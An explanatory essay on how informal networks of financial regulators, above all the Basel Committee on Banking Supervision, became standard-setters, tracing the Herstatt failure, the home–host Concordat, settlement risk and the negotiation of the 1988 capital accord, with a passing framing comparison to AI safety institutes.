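# How informal networks of financial regulators became standard-setting bodies, and whether AI safety institutes could follow

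## What a regulator network is and how one becomes formal

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision is a standing group of officials from central banks and bank supervisory agencies. Central bank governors from eleven rich countries set it up at the end of 1974, and it now has 45 member institutions from 28 jurisdictions. It writes international standards for banks, above all on how much capital a bank must have to absorb losses. No treaty created the Committee. Under its *Charter*, it has no formal authority over governments, and its decisions "do not have legal force".

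Many governments outside the Committee have nevertheless adopted its decisions. In 1988 the Committee called for banks to hold capital worth at least 8% of their risk-adjusted assets. Virtually every country with active international banks introduced the rule, according to the *History of the Basel Committee*, published by the Committee's host, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS). The Committee had no power to impose the rule, yet it had in effect drafted banking law for much of the world. Government-backed bodies that test advanced AI models, known as AI safety institutes, have now formed their own network, also without a treaty, and the financial bodies are an obvious precedent to compare it with.

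### Treaty organizations and regulator networks

Governments that want common rules usually negotiate a treaty and set up an organization under it. The Chicago Convention of 1944, for example, created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency. All 193 member states may send delegations to its Assembly, which meets every three years and approves the budget. The Assembly elects a smaller Council, which adopts the technical standards. A standard takes effect unless a majority of states object within a set period. It then binds every member, although a state that finds compliance impracticable may depart from it if it notifies ICAO immediately.

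Changing such an organization is slow. In October 2016, ICAO's members signed an amendment to enlarge its Council from 36 states to 40. The amendment needed 128 ratifications, and ICAO announced that Ecuador deposited the 128th on 12 June 2026. allAfrica's *Ethiopia Wins Seat On Expanded UN Aviation Council With 133 Votes* (2026) reported that the Assembly filled the four new seats that November, a little over ten years after the signing.

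A regulator network consists of national officials from the same kind of agency who deal with each other without going through their foreign ministries. According to the Bundesbank's *Basel Committee on Banking Supervision*, for example, Germany's seats on the Committee belong to a board member of its central bank and to the director of banking supervision at BaFin, its financial regulator. The Committee's charter asks for representatives senior enough to commit their own institutions. These representatives decide by consensus and take major decisions to a group of central bank governors and heads of supervision, who are usually their own superiors. The same group approves changes to the charter and receives the Committee's recommendations on new members, and no parliament has to ratify any of these decisions.

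Neither ICAO nor the Basel Committee enforces its own standards. ICAO describes implementation as a sovereign responsibility of state authorities, and Basel standards apply to banks only through national rules. A state that ignores an ICAO standard without disclosing it breaks a treaty, whereas a supervisor who ignores a Basel standard breaks a promise to colleagues. Lawyers call non-binding written international commitments like the Basel standards soft law. Verdier (2013) observes that financial regulation relies on soft law more than trade and environmental law do. The results have been uneven, and for years detailed rules on bank capital existed alongside negligible progress on insurance, hedge funds and credit rating agencies.

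### What the regulators do

A central bank issues a country's currency, influences interest rates and lends to banks that run short of cash. A bank supervisor licenses banks, inspects their books and can order a weak one to raise money or close. In some countries the central bank also supervises banks, while others have a separate agency do it or, like Germany, split supervision between the two. A securities regulator protects investors rather than depositors. It makes companies that sell shares or bonds to the public disclose their finances, pursues fraud and insider trading, and oversees brokers and exchanges.

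Many of bank supervisors' arguments are about capital, the funding that a bank does not have to pay back, which is mainly money from shareholders and profits the bank has kept. A bank with $100 million of loans might have raised $92 million from depositors and other lenders and $8 million from shareholders. If borrowers default on $5 million, the shareholders' stake shrinks to $3 million and the depositors and other lenders can still be repaid in full. If defaults reach $10 million, the shareholders have nothing left and the lenders are $2 million short. A minimum capital requirement sets how large a loss a bank can take before anyone other than its shareholders has to pay for it.

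Banks can gain a competitive advantage by holding less capital. If a bank with $8 million of capital makes a profit of $1 million, its shareholders earn a return of 12.5%. A rival with the same loans but only $4 million of capital needs half that profit for the same return, so it can charge its borrowers less, even after paying interest on the extra $4 million it has to borrow. A country that lets its banks hold little capital therefore helps them compete abroad, at some risk to everyone who deals with them. The Basel Committee wanted a common rule in 1988 partly to make banks safer and partly to remove this advantage.

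The rule also had to allow for the fact that some loans are safer than others. Supervisors multiply each asset by a percentage that stands for its risk, add up the results, and call the total risk-weighted assets. The capital ratio is then

capital ratio = capital ÷ risk-weighted assets.

If every loan in the example has a weight of 100%, the bank's ratio is 8%. If half the loans have a weight of 50%, risk-weighted assets fall to $75 million and the ratio rises to about 10.7%, though the bank's loans and capital have not changed. So whoever sets the weights has considerable influence over how strict the minimum is.

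A bank active in several countries can also escape full supervision. It may enter a foreign market through a branch, which is legally part of the bank, or through a subsidiary, which is a separate company under local law. The home supervisor, where the bank has its head office, may see only the parent's accounts and have no right to inspect premises abroad. The host supervisor sees the local office but little of the rest of the group, and may assume that the home supervisor is overseeing it. A badly run group could move its doubtful loans to a place where neither supervisor would see them. It could also count the same capital twice, once for the parent and again for a subsidiary in which the parent has invested it. Home supervisors usually address these problems by examining the accounts of the whole group, which they can do only if host supervisors share what they know. From the start, one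 of the Basel Committee's aims was that no bank should escape supervision, and a 1975 paper set out how home and host supervisors should share the work.

### Where the central bankers met

The officials who took this on already met regularly at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS). It opened in Basel, Switzerland, in 1930 to handle Germany's reparations for the First World War and foster cooperation among central banks. The BIS has always been both an international organization and a company owned by central banks, which is an unusual combination, and it now has 63 shareholders. It manages reserves for central banks and publishes research and statistics. Since the 1970s it has also hosted the main committees that set financial standards, so they have largely not needed to become separate legal entities.

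The founders of the Basel Committee came from the Group of Ten (G10). According to the UIA's *Group of Ten (G-10)*, this informal group dates from 1962, when its members agreed to lend the International Monetary Fund (IMF) extra money if needed. The ten were the United States, Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom, France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Sweden. Switzerland, which did not belong to the IMF, was the eleventh member, but the group kept its name.

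The BIS's *History* describes how the G10 central banks worked together in the 1960s, mostly through the BIS. They pooled gold to intervene in the private gold market, set up a currency swap network and repeatedly supported the pound and the French franc. So when two bank failures in 1974 showed how poorly banks' foreign business was supervised, the central banks already had more than a decade of practice in working together.

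### The theory of transgovernmental networks

In *Transgovernmental Relations and International Organizations*, published the year the Committee was founded, Keohane and Nye (1974) objected to the assumption that each state acts as a unit. Parts of different governments often deal with each other directly, and Keohane and Nye called this kind of contact transgovernmental when cabinets and chief executives do not control or closely guide it. Such relations are easier when officials know each other personally or when departments at home are in conflict. A supervisor who wants stricter rules than the finance ministry does may find better allies among foreign supervisors than in their own government, and an international organization gives them somewhere to meet.

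Thirty years later the legal scholar Slaughter (2004), in *A New World Order*, built a theory of global governance on the idea. She defined a network as "a pattern of regular and purposive relations among like government units" across borders. Her definition is broader than the earlier one because it doesn't require political leaders to keep their distance, so it can include meetings of finance ministers. Some of her networks mainly exchange information, some help their members enforce national laws against people who operate across borders, and some try to align national rules with a common standard. Many do more than one of these.

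In Slaughter's account, problems that cross borders seem to need global rules, but a world government would threaten liberty and be too distant from the people it governed. Networks avoid this dilemma because the officials in them keep their national jobs and remain answerable at home. Slaughter argues that these officials can only inform and persuade each other inside the network, but once persuaded, they can use their authority at home to turn what they discussed into law. This partly solves the puzzle of the Basel Committee, which needs no power over banks because its members already have that power.

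It is harder to say how much of the spread of rules is due to persuasion. Slaughter concedes that she cannot support her claims about the effects of networks systematically and has to generalize from clusters of examples. Some of the examples could also be explained by the power of a dominant regulator. The US Securities and Exchange Commission trained hundreds of foreign regulators a year in its own methods, and it generally asked foreign authorities to obtain any legal powers they lacked for American-style cooperation. Kal Raustiala, whose study of securities, antitrust and environmental regulators Slaughter draws on, argued that agreement on a single model depends on how far one agency dominates the field. Rules may spread through a network because they are convincing or because the regulator of the largest market prefers them, and it is hard to tell which from the outside.

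### Verdier's objection

The legal scholar Pierre-Hugues Verdier thought this literature was too hopeful. In *Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits* (2009), he accepts that regulators built networks where there were no treaties, and asks which problems these networks can solve.

He argues that they do well at coordination, where states want much the same thing and only have to agree on how to do it. Two antitrust authorities reviewing the same merger both gain if their procedures and timetables fit together, and neither has much reason to deviate afterwards. Bank capital is different because, although every country may prefer a common minimum to none, each would like a version that suits its own banks, so the choice of standard creates winners and losers. Once a standard exists, a country can also gain by quietly applying it less strictly than the others do, because the bank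 with $4 million of capital can undercut the one with $8 million.

Regulators are badly placed to deal with either difficulty. In a summary for the law blog Opinio Juris (2009), Verdier attributed this to domestic legislatures, courts and the industry itself, which hold regulators to national interests. Regulators also cannot bargain across subjects. A trade minister can give way on farm tariffs to win something on patents, but a bank supervisor can make concessions only on bank supervision. Disagreements therefore tend to end in a vague standard or in one that the powerful states impose. Regulators then come under pressure to bend the rule for domestic firms, and the standard unravels because the network can neither monitor nor punish them.

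Verdier tested the argument on banking, securities and antitrust. Cooperation against securities fraud worked among countries with developed capital markets but ran into trouble with offshore financial centres, some of which attract business by regulating lightly. The 1988 capital rule raised capital levels worldwide in the early 1990s, but banks then gradually won looser treatment from their national regulators. Three cases cannot establish a general law, but they show the pattern his theory predicts, and he found it in networks that other scholars regarded as successes.

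A defender of networks disputed the verdict in *Response to Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits* (2009), on the same blog, citing achievements in bank capital, accounting standards and the mutual recognition of drug regulation. Both sides could cite bank capital because one measured the adoption of a standard and the other measured its erosion. Zaring complained in *What Makes Networks Effective* (2009) that theorists had not explained why some networks succeed and others fail, or even agreed on what success was.

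Verdier's objection is partly about the pressures regulators face at home, which no redesign of a network will remove. It is also that networks in 2009 had no means of checking whether members kept their commitments, but a network can acquire those means. Since 2012 the Basel Committee has run a programme that publishes members' progress in adopting its standards and conducts peer reviews, in which officials from some members examine the rules of others.

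### The six parts of formalization

Peer review is one of several features that an informal group may take on. Formalization here means gaining the following six over time.

| Part | What it consists of |
|---|---|
| Written mandate | A charter or similar text that sets out the body's purpose and tasks |
| Permanent staff | People who carry on the body's work between meetings |
| Membership rules | Criteria for joining, and a procedure for admitting or removing members |
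| Legal personality | The capacity to own property, sign contracts, hire staff and be sued in its own name |
| Commitments by members | Written promises, for instance to adopt the body's standards by a certain date |
| Checks on members | Reports or peer reviews that show whether members keep their promises |

A body can gain some of these without the others. An association could have full legal personality but require nothing of its members beyond a subscription, and another could collect commitments from its members without checking whether they keep them. Most of these also come in degrees. The Basel Committee has a permanent secretariat, but the BIS provides it, and most of its professional staff are on temporary loan from member institutions.

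The six also serve different purposes. Legal personality lets a body rent an office, but it does little to stop a member from favouring its own banks. Peer review addresses that favouritism directly because colleagues may find out when a regulator bends a rule, though the strength of the deterrent depends on how much the regulator, or the market, cares. A body with all six could still issue only soft law, because none of them makes its standards legally binding.

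Formal checks of this kind also cannot explain why the 1988 rule caught on. The Committee confirmed in September 1993 that the G10's large international banks met the 8% minimum, more than eighteen years before it began its programme of peer reviews.

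## The Herstatt failure of 1974 and the founding of the Basel Committee

Bankhaus Herstatt, a private bank in Cologne, was only the thirty-fifth largest bank in West Germany. The German authorities closed it on 26 June 1974 because it had lost more on foreign exchange than it could cover. The closure disrupted payments between banks in several countries for weeks, and by the end of the year the G10 central bank governors had set up the Basel Committee.

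### How Herstatt lost its money

After the Second World War, governments kept exchange rates within narrow limits under the Bretton Woods system. By March 1973 most major currencies floated, and a bank could make or lose a great deal by trading them. Much of this trade used forward contracts, in which two parties set the rate for exchanging currencies at a later date. Suppose a bank agrees to buy $10 million in three months at 2.50 marks to the dollar, and the dollar then falls to 2.40. The bank must pay 25 million marks for dollars worth 24 million. It could have protected itself by also agreeing to sell $10 million. A bank's open position is the amount it leaves unprotected.

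Foreign exchange grew from 9% of Herstatt's ordinary income in 1972 to 57% in 1973, according to the government's answer to members of parliament, published as the Deutscher Bundestag's *Zusammenbruch des Bankhauses I. D. Herstatt* (1974). The bank bet mainly on the dollar, first that it would fall and then, from late 1973, that it would rise. Both times the rate eventually moved against the bank. Herstatt's head assured supervisors that an internal limit capped open positions at 25 million marks.

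The Bundesbank noted a report from Switzerland about Herstatt's large currency commitments as early as March 1972, and rumours reached the federal banking supervisory office in the summer of 1973. At the governors' meeting in Basel on 11 and 12 February 1974, officials from foreign central banks told the Bundesbank's president, Karl Klasen, that Herstatt was trading forward on a very large scale. Partly because of this, the supervisory office asked Herstatt's auditors two weeks later to look closely at its foreign exchange business. The auditors, who relied mainly on what the bank's management told them, found nothing wrong. The central bankers' contacts had produced an accurate warning four months before the failure, but the supervisors did not verify it independently of the bank's management.

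### 26 June 1974

The Bundesbank learned of Herstatt's losses on the evening of Saturday 22 June, and the supervisory office learned of them a day later. The known losses came to 470 million marks. Hans Gerling, the bank's majority owner, offered to acknowledge a debt for that amount but put up no security. Three large banks refused to guarantee the rest of the rescue because they could not tell how big the real loss was, and Gerling withdrew his offer. The talks broke down on the afternoon of Wednesday 26 June.

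Herstatt's trading partners had paid it as usual that day. The two halves of a currency trade normally settle in different places. Marks move between accounts in Germany and dollars between accounts in New York, each during local business hours, so a bank buying dollars from Herstatt paid its marks first and waited for New York to open. The dollars were to come from Herstatt's account at Chase Manhattan, the correspondent bank that made Herstatt's payments in New York.

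The supervisors closed Herstatt at 15:30 according to *Settlement risk in foreign exchange markets and CLS Bank* (Galati, 2002), or at 16:00 according to *Basel III A* (McNamara, Piontek and Metrick, 2014). The German banking day was over, but it was still morning in New York and most of the dollars Herstatt owed had not been paid. Chase stopped all payments from Herstatt's account. A bank that had paid Herstatt 25 million marks a few hours earlier now had only a claim for $10 million against an insolvent company. Bankers have since called the risk of paying out one currency and never receiving the other "Herstatt risk". The more general name is settlement risk.

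Galati puts the trades due for settlement with Herstatt at about $200 million. McNamara and colleagues estimate its counterparties' total losses at about $600 million, and American Banker's *Bankhaus Herstatt icon of systemic risk* (2011) puts them at $620 million. The larger figures may include losses on forward contracts that were not yet due, which the other banks had to replace at whatever rate they could get.

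Members of the Bundestag asked why the supervisors had not waited for a weekend to close the bank. The government replied that once the bank was known to be insolvent, any delay would have let well-informed creditors withdraw their money at the expense of the others, and that closing a bank always interrupts some business. Waiting a few more hours would have let Herstatt make that day's dollar payments, but would have left less for its 37,000 depositors and other creditors to share.

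The damage then spread to banks that had never dealt with Herstatt. Norman (2015), in *BoE archives reveal little known lesson from the 1974 failure of Herstatt*, describes how New York banks held back payments until they saw that the money to cover them had arrived. Each bank was waiting for the others, and on two or three days clearing ran until one in the morning. Over three days, the gross amount paid through New York's main system for such payments fell by an estimated 60%. On 1 July the New York Clearing House, which the banks ran jointly, tried to restart the flow by letting banks recall payments until the following morning.

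This reassured the payer but left the recipient unsure whether the money was there. The chairman of the London clearing banks protested to New York on 16 July, and his Dutch counterpart did so a week later. The London bank Schroders told the Bank of England that raising six-month deposits now took half a day instead of five minutes.

### Other losses that year

Franklin National Bank in New York lost $45.8 million on foreign exchange in the first five months of 1974, and regulators declared it insolvent on 8 October. It was the twentieth-largest bank in the United States and the biggest American bank to fail up to then. Time's *Collapse on the Rhine*, written soon after Herstatt's closure, reported currency losses of perhaps $110 million at Westdeutsche Landesbank and $50 million at Union Bank of Switzerland, both of which survived.

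Two British cases would matter more for the Committee's early work. In August 1974 Lloyds Bank International discovered that Marc Colombo, a 28-year-old dealer at its branch in Lugano, Switzerland, had hidden losses of 222.3 million Swiss francs, about £33.5 million. The historian Catherine Schenk reconstructs the case in *Rogue Trading at Lloyds Bank International, 1974* (2017). Colombo had ignored his overnight limit of 5 million francs and hidden copies of his contracts in a box, while the branch manager signed his reports without checking them. The general manager in Geneva responsible for overseeing Lugano had inspected it once, in the month Colombo arrived. The bank found out only because someone at a French bank noticed an unusual pile of paperwork and telephoned a friend, Lloyds's chief currency dealer.

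The other case was the Israel-British Bank, an Israeli bank with a subsidiary in London. It had been involved in fraud and used a Swiss bank to hide part of its business. When it failed, authorities in more than one country could reasonably have thought another authority was responsible for it.

### From the governors' meetings to the Committee

The governors discussed Herstatt at the BIS in early July, when Charles Coombs of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York described how payments in New York had become blocked. In September they announced that central banks could lend to banks in the international markets and would do so if necessary, but they declined to set rules for this in advance. A central bank that promises such loans is called a lender of last resort, and none of the governors wanted their own bank to take that role for the whole world.

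The governors asked for an "early warning system" to help them avoid a repetition, as Schenk (2024) explains in *Moving Money*. At the end of 1974 they set up a committee of supervisors, then called the Committee on Banking Regulations and Supervisory Practices. Historians usually credit the idea to Gordon Richardson, the Governor of the Bank of England, whose head of supervision, George Blunden, became its first chairman. Blunden doubted that formal monitoring of banks across borders would work and preferred to improve supervision at home. In a speech in 1977 he called bank supervision "a jealously guarded national prerogative" and thought it highly unlikely that it would be subordinated to an international authority.

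The Committee first met on 6 and 7 February 1975. *Basel banking supervisors and the construction of an international standard-setter institution* (Drach, 2018) reconstructs the early Committee from archives and the careers of its first members. Each of the eleven G10 countries and Luxembourg was supposed to send two delegates. About half of the delegates worked in bank supervision and the other half in the foreign exchange departments of central banks, as one might expect after a year of currency losses. The Committee was meant to let people who did not know each other well exchange ideas and information, not to harmonize national rules.

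The members were senior officials, though a rank below the governors. Charles Goodhart, who wrote a history of the Committee's first decades, counted 127 people who attended between 1975 and 1987, including 22 each from the United States and Japan but only four from Canada. Drach found biographies for 50 of them. Thirteen had worked in the private sector at some point, and 24 had spent at least a year in an international post or belonged to several other international groups. Of the 34 whose education he could trace, 22 had studied law and 20 economics, some of them both. No specific training in bank supervision existed at the time, so members gained most of their expertise on the job. Drach's sample is only a rough guide to the membership because it leans towards people who later became prominent and includes almost no Japanese members.

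Some delegates did not work for central banks. Germany and Switzerland sent officials from separate supervisory agencies, which sometimes had difficult relations with their countries' central banks. The Committee therefore included people whom the governors' own meetings left out. In February 1974 the warning about Herstatt had gone to the president of the Bundesbank, but the supervisory office had the power to close Herstatt.

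### Whether Herstatt caused the Committee

The BIS says the Committee was created in the aftermath of "serious disturbances" in currency and banking markets, and names Herstatt's failure as the most notable. The timing and the governors' request for an early warning system both support this account. The governors probably would not have created a new committee at that moment without the events of summer 1974.

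But supervisors were already cooperating across borders. Officials from the European Economic Community had met since 1972 in an informal Groupe de Contact, and the Nordic countries had their own group. At least seven European members of the Basel Committee also belonged to the Groupe de Contact, though not always at the same time. In early 1973 the Federal Reserve set up an internal committee on the regulation of international banking, and two of its members later became delegates in Basel. This suggests that supervisors would have needed a wider forum sooner or later, since banks were expanding abroad and the European group did not include the United States or Japan.

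Herstatt gave the governors a reason to act in 1974, but most of the Committee's work arose from the growth of international banking. Schenk observes that the Committee soon turned from early warning to the question of which country should supervise a bank's foreign branches and subsidiaries. Drach traces those discussions to the Israel-British Bank. Herstatt's main losses arose at a German bank under a German supervisor, and a clear division of duties between countries would not have prevented them. The Committee also did not take up settlement risk, which was why a small bank's failure had caused such wide alarm.

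### The Concordat

The division of duties began with a paper by Huib Muller of the Dutch central bank, dated 23 May 1975. The Committee redrafted the paper and sent it to the governors that autumn. It became public only in 1979, by then known as the Concordat. Under it, no bank was to escape supervision, and both the home and the host authority were to be satisfied that the supervision was adequate.

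It then distinguished between liquidity (whether a bank has the cash to make its payments when due) and solvency (whether its assets are worth more than its debts). Host supervisors took the main responsibility for liquidity because a foreign office borrows and pays in the local market. Responsibility for solvency depended on the legal form of the office.

Lugano, for example, was a branch, so its losses belonged to Lloyds Bank International in London. The loss of 222.3 million francs exceeded the capital assigned to all three of the bank's Swiss branches, but it amounted to two-thirds of the bank's authorized capital, and the wider Lloyds group could absorb it easily. Only the British authorities were in a position to judge whether the bank was solvent. Under the Concordat, the Swiss would have monitored whether the branch could meet its payments, and the Bank of England would have monitored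 whether the bank could bear the branch's losses.

If the Lugano office had been a subsidiary with no more capital than the three branches had, the same loss would have made it insolvent. Its Swiss creditors would have had a legal claim on Lloyds in London only if Lloyds had given a guarantee. The Concordat therefore gave the host supervisor the main responsibility for a subsidiary's solvency. It also asked the home supervisor to take the subsidiary into account, because a parent bank might feel morally obliged to rescue it and a rescue could weaken the parent.

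Drach notes that the agreement was deliberately vague, which spared the members a long negotiation. It also drew on what the Nordic supervisors already did. In practice, supervisors often lacked the information they needed, and some countries' bank secrecy laws prevented them from sharing information. The agreement did not settle who would lend to a foreign office that ran out of cash.

Banks could still use subsidiaries to get round solvency rules at home, because supervisors usually left subsidiaries out of the calculation. The remedy was consolidation, which means examining the accounts of the whole group. The idea came to Basel from the Groupe de Contact, which did most of the early work. Hugo Coljé, another Dutch official, presented it to the Committee in October 1977, and the governors strongly endorsed it in December 1978.

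Members used the Committee to win arguments at home, as Keohane and Nye's theory would predict. A Swedish delegate, Danielsson, admitted in June 1978 that he could not persuade his own colleagues of the need for consolidation, so he wanted a report to the governors to strengthen his case. Blunden had told members in 1975 that they could legitimately cite the Committee's conclusions in discussions with their banks. Swiss banks resisted consolidation. Counting their foreign subsidiaries revealed that several of them had too little capital.

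Countries adopted consolidation unevenly. The Dutch and the Americans moved early, Japan tightened its measures in 1978, and Germany relied on a gentlemen's agreement with its banks because it had no legal basis for anything firmer. The Committee promoted the method at a conference of supervisors in London in July 1979, the first in a series that usually drew delegates from about a hundred countries. In 1983, eleven years after the Groupe de Contact began to meet, a European directive legally required consolidation in the Community.

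### Banco Ambrosiano and BCCI

Banco Ambrosiano, a large bank in Milan, collapsed in the summer of 1982. It had borrowed heavily from foreign banks through a Luxembourg subsidiary. The subsidiary was legally a holding company, not a bank, so Luxembourg's banking authorities did not supervise it, and Italian supervisors could not see clearly what it was doing. After the collapse, the Bank of Italy organized support for the Milan bank's depositors but refused to cover the Luxembourg company's debts. The 1975 principles had divided responsibility for supervising foreign banks, but not for holding companies like this one that borrowed as a bank would.

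The Committee issued a revised Concordat in May 1983. The new text incorporated consolidation and addressed groups that included holding companies. Under the revision, a host authority that considered a bank's home supervision inadequate could discourage or forbid the bank's offices on its territory, and a home authority could discourage its banks from operating where local supervision was weak. The revision also made explicit that the Concordat did not cover lending of last resort, on which central banks still did not want to commit themselves.

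The Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) got round these principles on a larger scale. Its holding company was in Luxembourg, its two main banks were licensed in Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands, and its managers ran much of the business from London. Luxembourg's regulators were nominally home supervisors but could see only a small part of the group. In the late 1980s supervisors from several countries began meeting to compare what they knew, but none was responsible for the whole group. Auditors eventually uncovered massive fraud, and regulators in several countries jointly closed BCCI in July 1991.

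A year later the Committee reissued some of the Concordat's principles as minimum standards. Under these standards, an authority capable of consolidated supervision should oversee every international banking group. A bank should obtain the consent of both its home and its host supervisor before opening a foreign establishment, and the home supervisor should have the right to collect information from that establishment. If a host supervisor finds that a bank does not meet the standards, it can restrict the bank's activities or keep it out.

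The standards still had no legal force, and the Committee could only invite authorities outside the G10 to endorse them. But under the last provision, a host supervisor could use its licensing powers against a bank from a country that ignored the standards, so a country with weak supervision risked its banks' access to foreign markets. Verdier is right that a network cannot punish its members, but a member can sometimes punish another if it controls entry to a market that others want. This works only when the host is willing to turn business away. In 1996 a joint group that included supervisors from offshore centres was still proposing ways to overcome obstacles to consolidated supervision, and supervisors from 140 countries endorsed its report.

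### Settlement risk

BCCI's closure also repeated what had happened to Herstatt's counterparties, because seventeen years later banks were still settling the two halves of a currency trade separately. Industrial Bank of Japan had paid yen to BCCI but had not received its dollars when the regulators stepped in, and it lost more than $25 million, according to FX Markets' *IBJ Loses More Than $25 Million In BCCI Shutdown*.

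The governors had left this problem to other groups. In 1981 a new group of experts on payment systems began to meet in Basel under George Blunden, who had chaired the Basel Committee until 1977. In 1990 the group became the permanent Committee on Payment and Settlement Systems, and another central bank group set minimum standards for private schemes that net payments across borders. Netting means two banks offset what they owe each other and pay only the difference. If one bank owes another $50 million and is owed $45 million, a payment of $5 million settles both debts. Netting reduced the amounts at risk, but a bank could still pay what it owed and not receive what it was due.

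Banks showed little urgency about settlement risk. When the payments committee surveyed 63 internationally active banks about their practices at the end of 1993, only 11% measured the risk properly. A separate survey in 1995 found that more than three days could pass between the time a bank could no longer cancel its own payment and the time it confirmed that the other currency had arrived. By then, banks were arranging about $1.25 trillion of currency trades a day, according to the Committee on Payment and Settlement Systems' *Settlement risk in foreign exchange transactions* (1996).

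The central banks still wanted the industry to find the solution, with their encouragement. Schenk attributes the eventual breakthrough to the payments committee's warning that it might pass the matter to the Basel Committee, which could make banks hold capital against settlement risk. Two rival netting schemes, one mainly European and the other American, then agreed to merge into CLS Bank, which a group of large currency-trading banks had set up in 1997 to develop a common system. The threat was credible, as it could not have been in 1975, because the Basel Committee now had a capital accord that banks took seriously.

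CLS began operating in September 2002, twenty-eight years after Herstatt failed. Its members hold accounts with it in several currencies. When two members trade euros for dollars, CLS moves both currencies between their accounts at the same moment, or moves neither. If a member's counterparty fails, the member therefore does not lose the full value of the trade, but it may still be short of the dollars it expected that day and have to find them elsewhere.

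Schenk (2026) blames the long delay on technical and legal obstacles that banks could not overcome alone and on central banks' difficulty in coordinating with each other, in her later chapter *Forgotten and remembered nightmares Herstatt Risk in the global payments system*. CLS started with seven currencies and had 18 by 2023, so banks that trade in other currencies still need another way to protect themselves from the risk.

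## The 1988 Basel Capital Accord and the US–UK deal behind it

The Basel Committee gained this influence over banks through its capital accord of July 1988. Its members had agreed for years that banks needed more capital, but not on what counted as capital. They settled the matter within eighteen months of a deal that the American and British supervisors had made on their own.

### Falling capital and the debt crisis

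Banks' assets had long been growing faster than their capital. McNamara and colleagues reproduce figures showing that US banks' equity fell from about 8% of their assets in 1960 to below 6% by 1975. Large banks also lent heavily to Latin American governments in the 1970s. In August 1982 Mexico announced that it could not keep up payments on its foreign debt, and other countries soon followed. The largest American banks had lent developing countries more than their capital, so a general default would have made them insolvent.

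American supervisors had only recently begun to set numerical capital minimums. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises nationally chartered banks, published common capital standards in December 1981. But they set no formal minimum for multinational banks, as *Capital Requirements and Bank Behaviour* (Jackson, Furfine and colleagues, 1999) notes. These banks had the largest foreign loans.

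In 1983 the Reagan administration asked Congress for $8.4 billion for the IMF, which was lending to the debtor countries. Many members of Congress saw this as a taxpayer-funded rescue of the banks and demanded stricter supervision in return. The International Lending Supervision Act, passed that November, required the federal agencies to set minimum capital levels for banks. It also told the chairman of the Federal Reserve and the Treasury secretary to encourage other major banking countries to strengthen their banks' capital. American banks had a strong interest in this effort abroad, because they would have lost business to foreign rivals if the minimum had applied only to them.

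### Stalemate in Basel

Paul Volcker, the Federal Reserve's chairman, raised the subject with the G10 governors in 1984. According to the BIS, Committee members had already resolved to stop the erosion of capital in their banking systems, and they broadly agreed that a bank's capital should depend on how risky its business is. France had introduced a risk-related standard in 1979 and the Bank of England in 1980.

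The Basel Committee's members could not agree on a definition of capital. American supervisors counted the reserves that banks set aside against future loan losses. British supervisors counted the increase in value of a bank's own buildings. Japanese banks owned many shares in other companies, bought cheaply long before, and Japanese supervisors counted 70% of the unrealized gain on them. German supervisors wanted to count little beyond shareholders' money and published reserves. Common equity, the money that belongs to ordinary shareholders, was the only item all the members accepted. Each country had reason to defend its own list, because a narrower definition would have made its banks look weaker without any change in their business.

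In 1986 the Committee published a paper on off-balance-sheet business, meaning commitments such as guarantees that cost a bank money only if something goes wrong. Lichtenstein (1988), in *Introductory Note to the Basle Committee Paper on Proposals for International Convergence*, stressed that the Committee wanted only "to encourage" a coordinated response and disclaimed any intention to be prescriptive. She saw a difficulty in leaving the rules to national authorities, because each had an interest in favouring its own banks, as Verdier also argued later.

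### The agreement of January 1987

Meanwhile, the American agencies worked on their own rule. Their existing standard compared capital with total assets, so a bank needed as much capital for a US government bond as for a loan to a risky company. It also ignored off-balance-sheet business, which was growing fast. At the ten largest American banks, standby letters of credit, a type of guarantee, grew from 7.6% of total assets at the end of 1981 to 11.6% by mid-1985. In January 1986 the agencies proposed a supplementary ratio that weighted assets by risk and counted some off-balance-sheet commitments.

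Most of the banks that commented supported the idea in principle, but many objected that foreign competitors would face no such rule and could undercut them. The Bank of England was revising a similar system at the time. In the autumn of 1986 the American agencies put their proposal aside and began to negotiate with the Bank. The two sides published a joint scheme about three months later, on 8 January 1987.

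The Bank of England and Federal Reserve's *Agreed proposal of the United States Federal Banking Supervisory Authorities* (1987) sorted assets into five classes, with weights of 0, 10, 25, 50 and 100%. It also converted off-balance-sheet items into equivalent loans. A $10 million commercial letter of credit, for example, would count as a $5 million loan, because banks seldom lost money on such letters.

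The capital in the new ratio had to be able to absorb losses while the bank stayed in business. Shareholders' money and retained profits counted without limit. Some preferred shares and perpetual debt also counted, up to half of what remained of that amount after deducting intangible assets such as goodwill. Goodwill is the amount a bank pays for another company above the value of its identifiable assets. A bank with $100 million of shareholders' money and retained profits and $10 million of intangibles could therefore count up to $45 million of these preferred shares and debt.

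Both sides made concessions. The Americans accepted risk weights close to those already used in London, although they kept their old ratios alongside the new one. The Bank of England dropped its weights of 150% and 200% for some riskier assets. It also agreed to a published minimum for all banks, in addition to the confidential and usually higher ratio it would set for each one. Where the two sides could not agree, they allowed national exceptions. British banks weighted loans to local authorities at 25%, while American banks weighted comparable loans to states and cities at 50%. Two of the three American agencies also dissented in a footnote from the higher weight for longer-term government bonds.

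The proposal mattered because two supervisors had agreed on a measure, and because of the range of banks they meant to apply it to. It did not specify the minimum ratio. The Bank of England's *Convergence of capital adequacy in the UK and US* (1987), a notice to banks issued the same day, said the eventual minimum would cover all banks in both countries, including the local subsidiaries of foreign banks. In the notice, the Bank also hoped that other countries, "notably Japan", would follow.

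### Japan and the other Europeans

Talks with Japan had begun in late 1986, before the announcement. Senior Japanese officials had expressed support for closer cooperation, but their banks depended on unrealized gains that the American and British definition of capital excluded. A foreign bank that wanted to grow in New York or London now had to take into account a standard its home supervisor had not helped to write. In April 1987 the Committee began to consider extending the bilateral agreement to all twelve of its member countries. It published a joint proposal on 10 December.

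The compromise divided capital into two tiers. Core capital (tier 1) consisted of the items that everyone accepted. Supplementary capital (tier 2) included most of the other items that individual countries wanted to count, but a bank could not count more of it than it had core capital. Germany therefore got a strict definition for half of the requirement and had to accept a looser one for the other half. Japanese banks could count 45% of their unrealized gains as supplementary capital. For example, if a Japanese bank had bought shares for 10 billion yen that were now worth 50 billion, its unrealized gain was 40 billion. The bank could count 18 billion of this under the Committee's rule, compared with 28 billion under Japan's own rule and nothing under the US–UK proposal.

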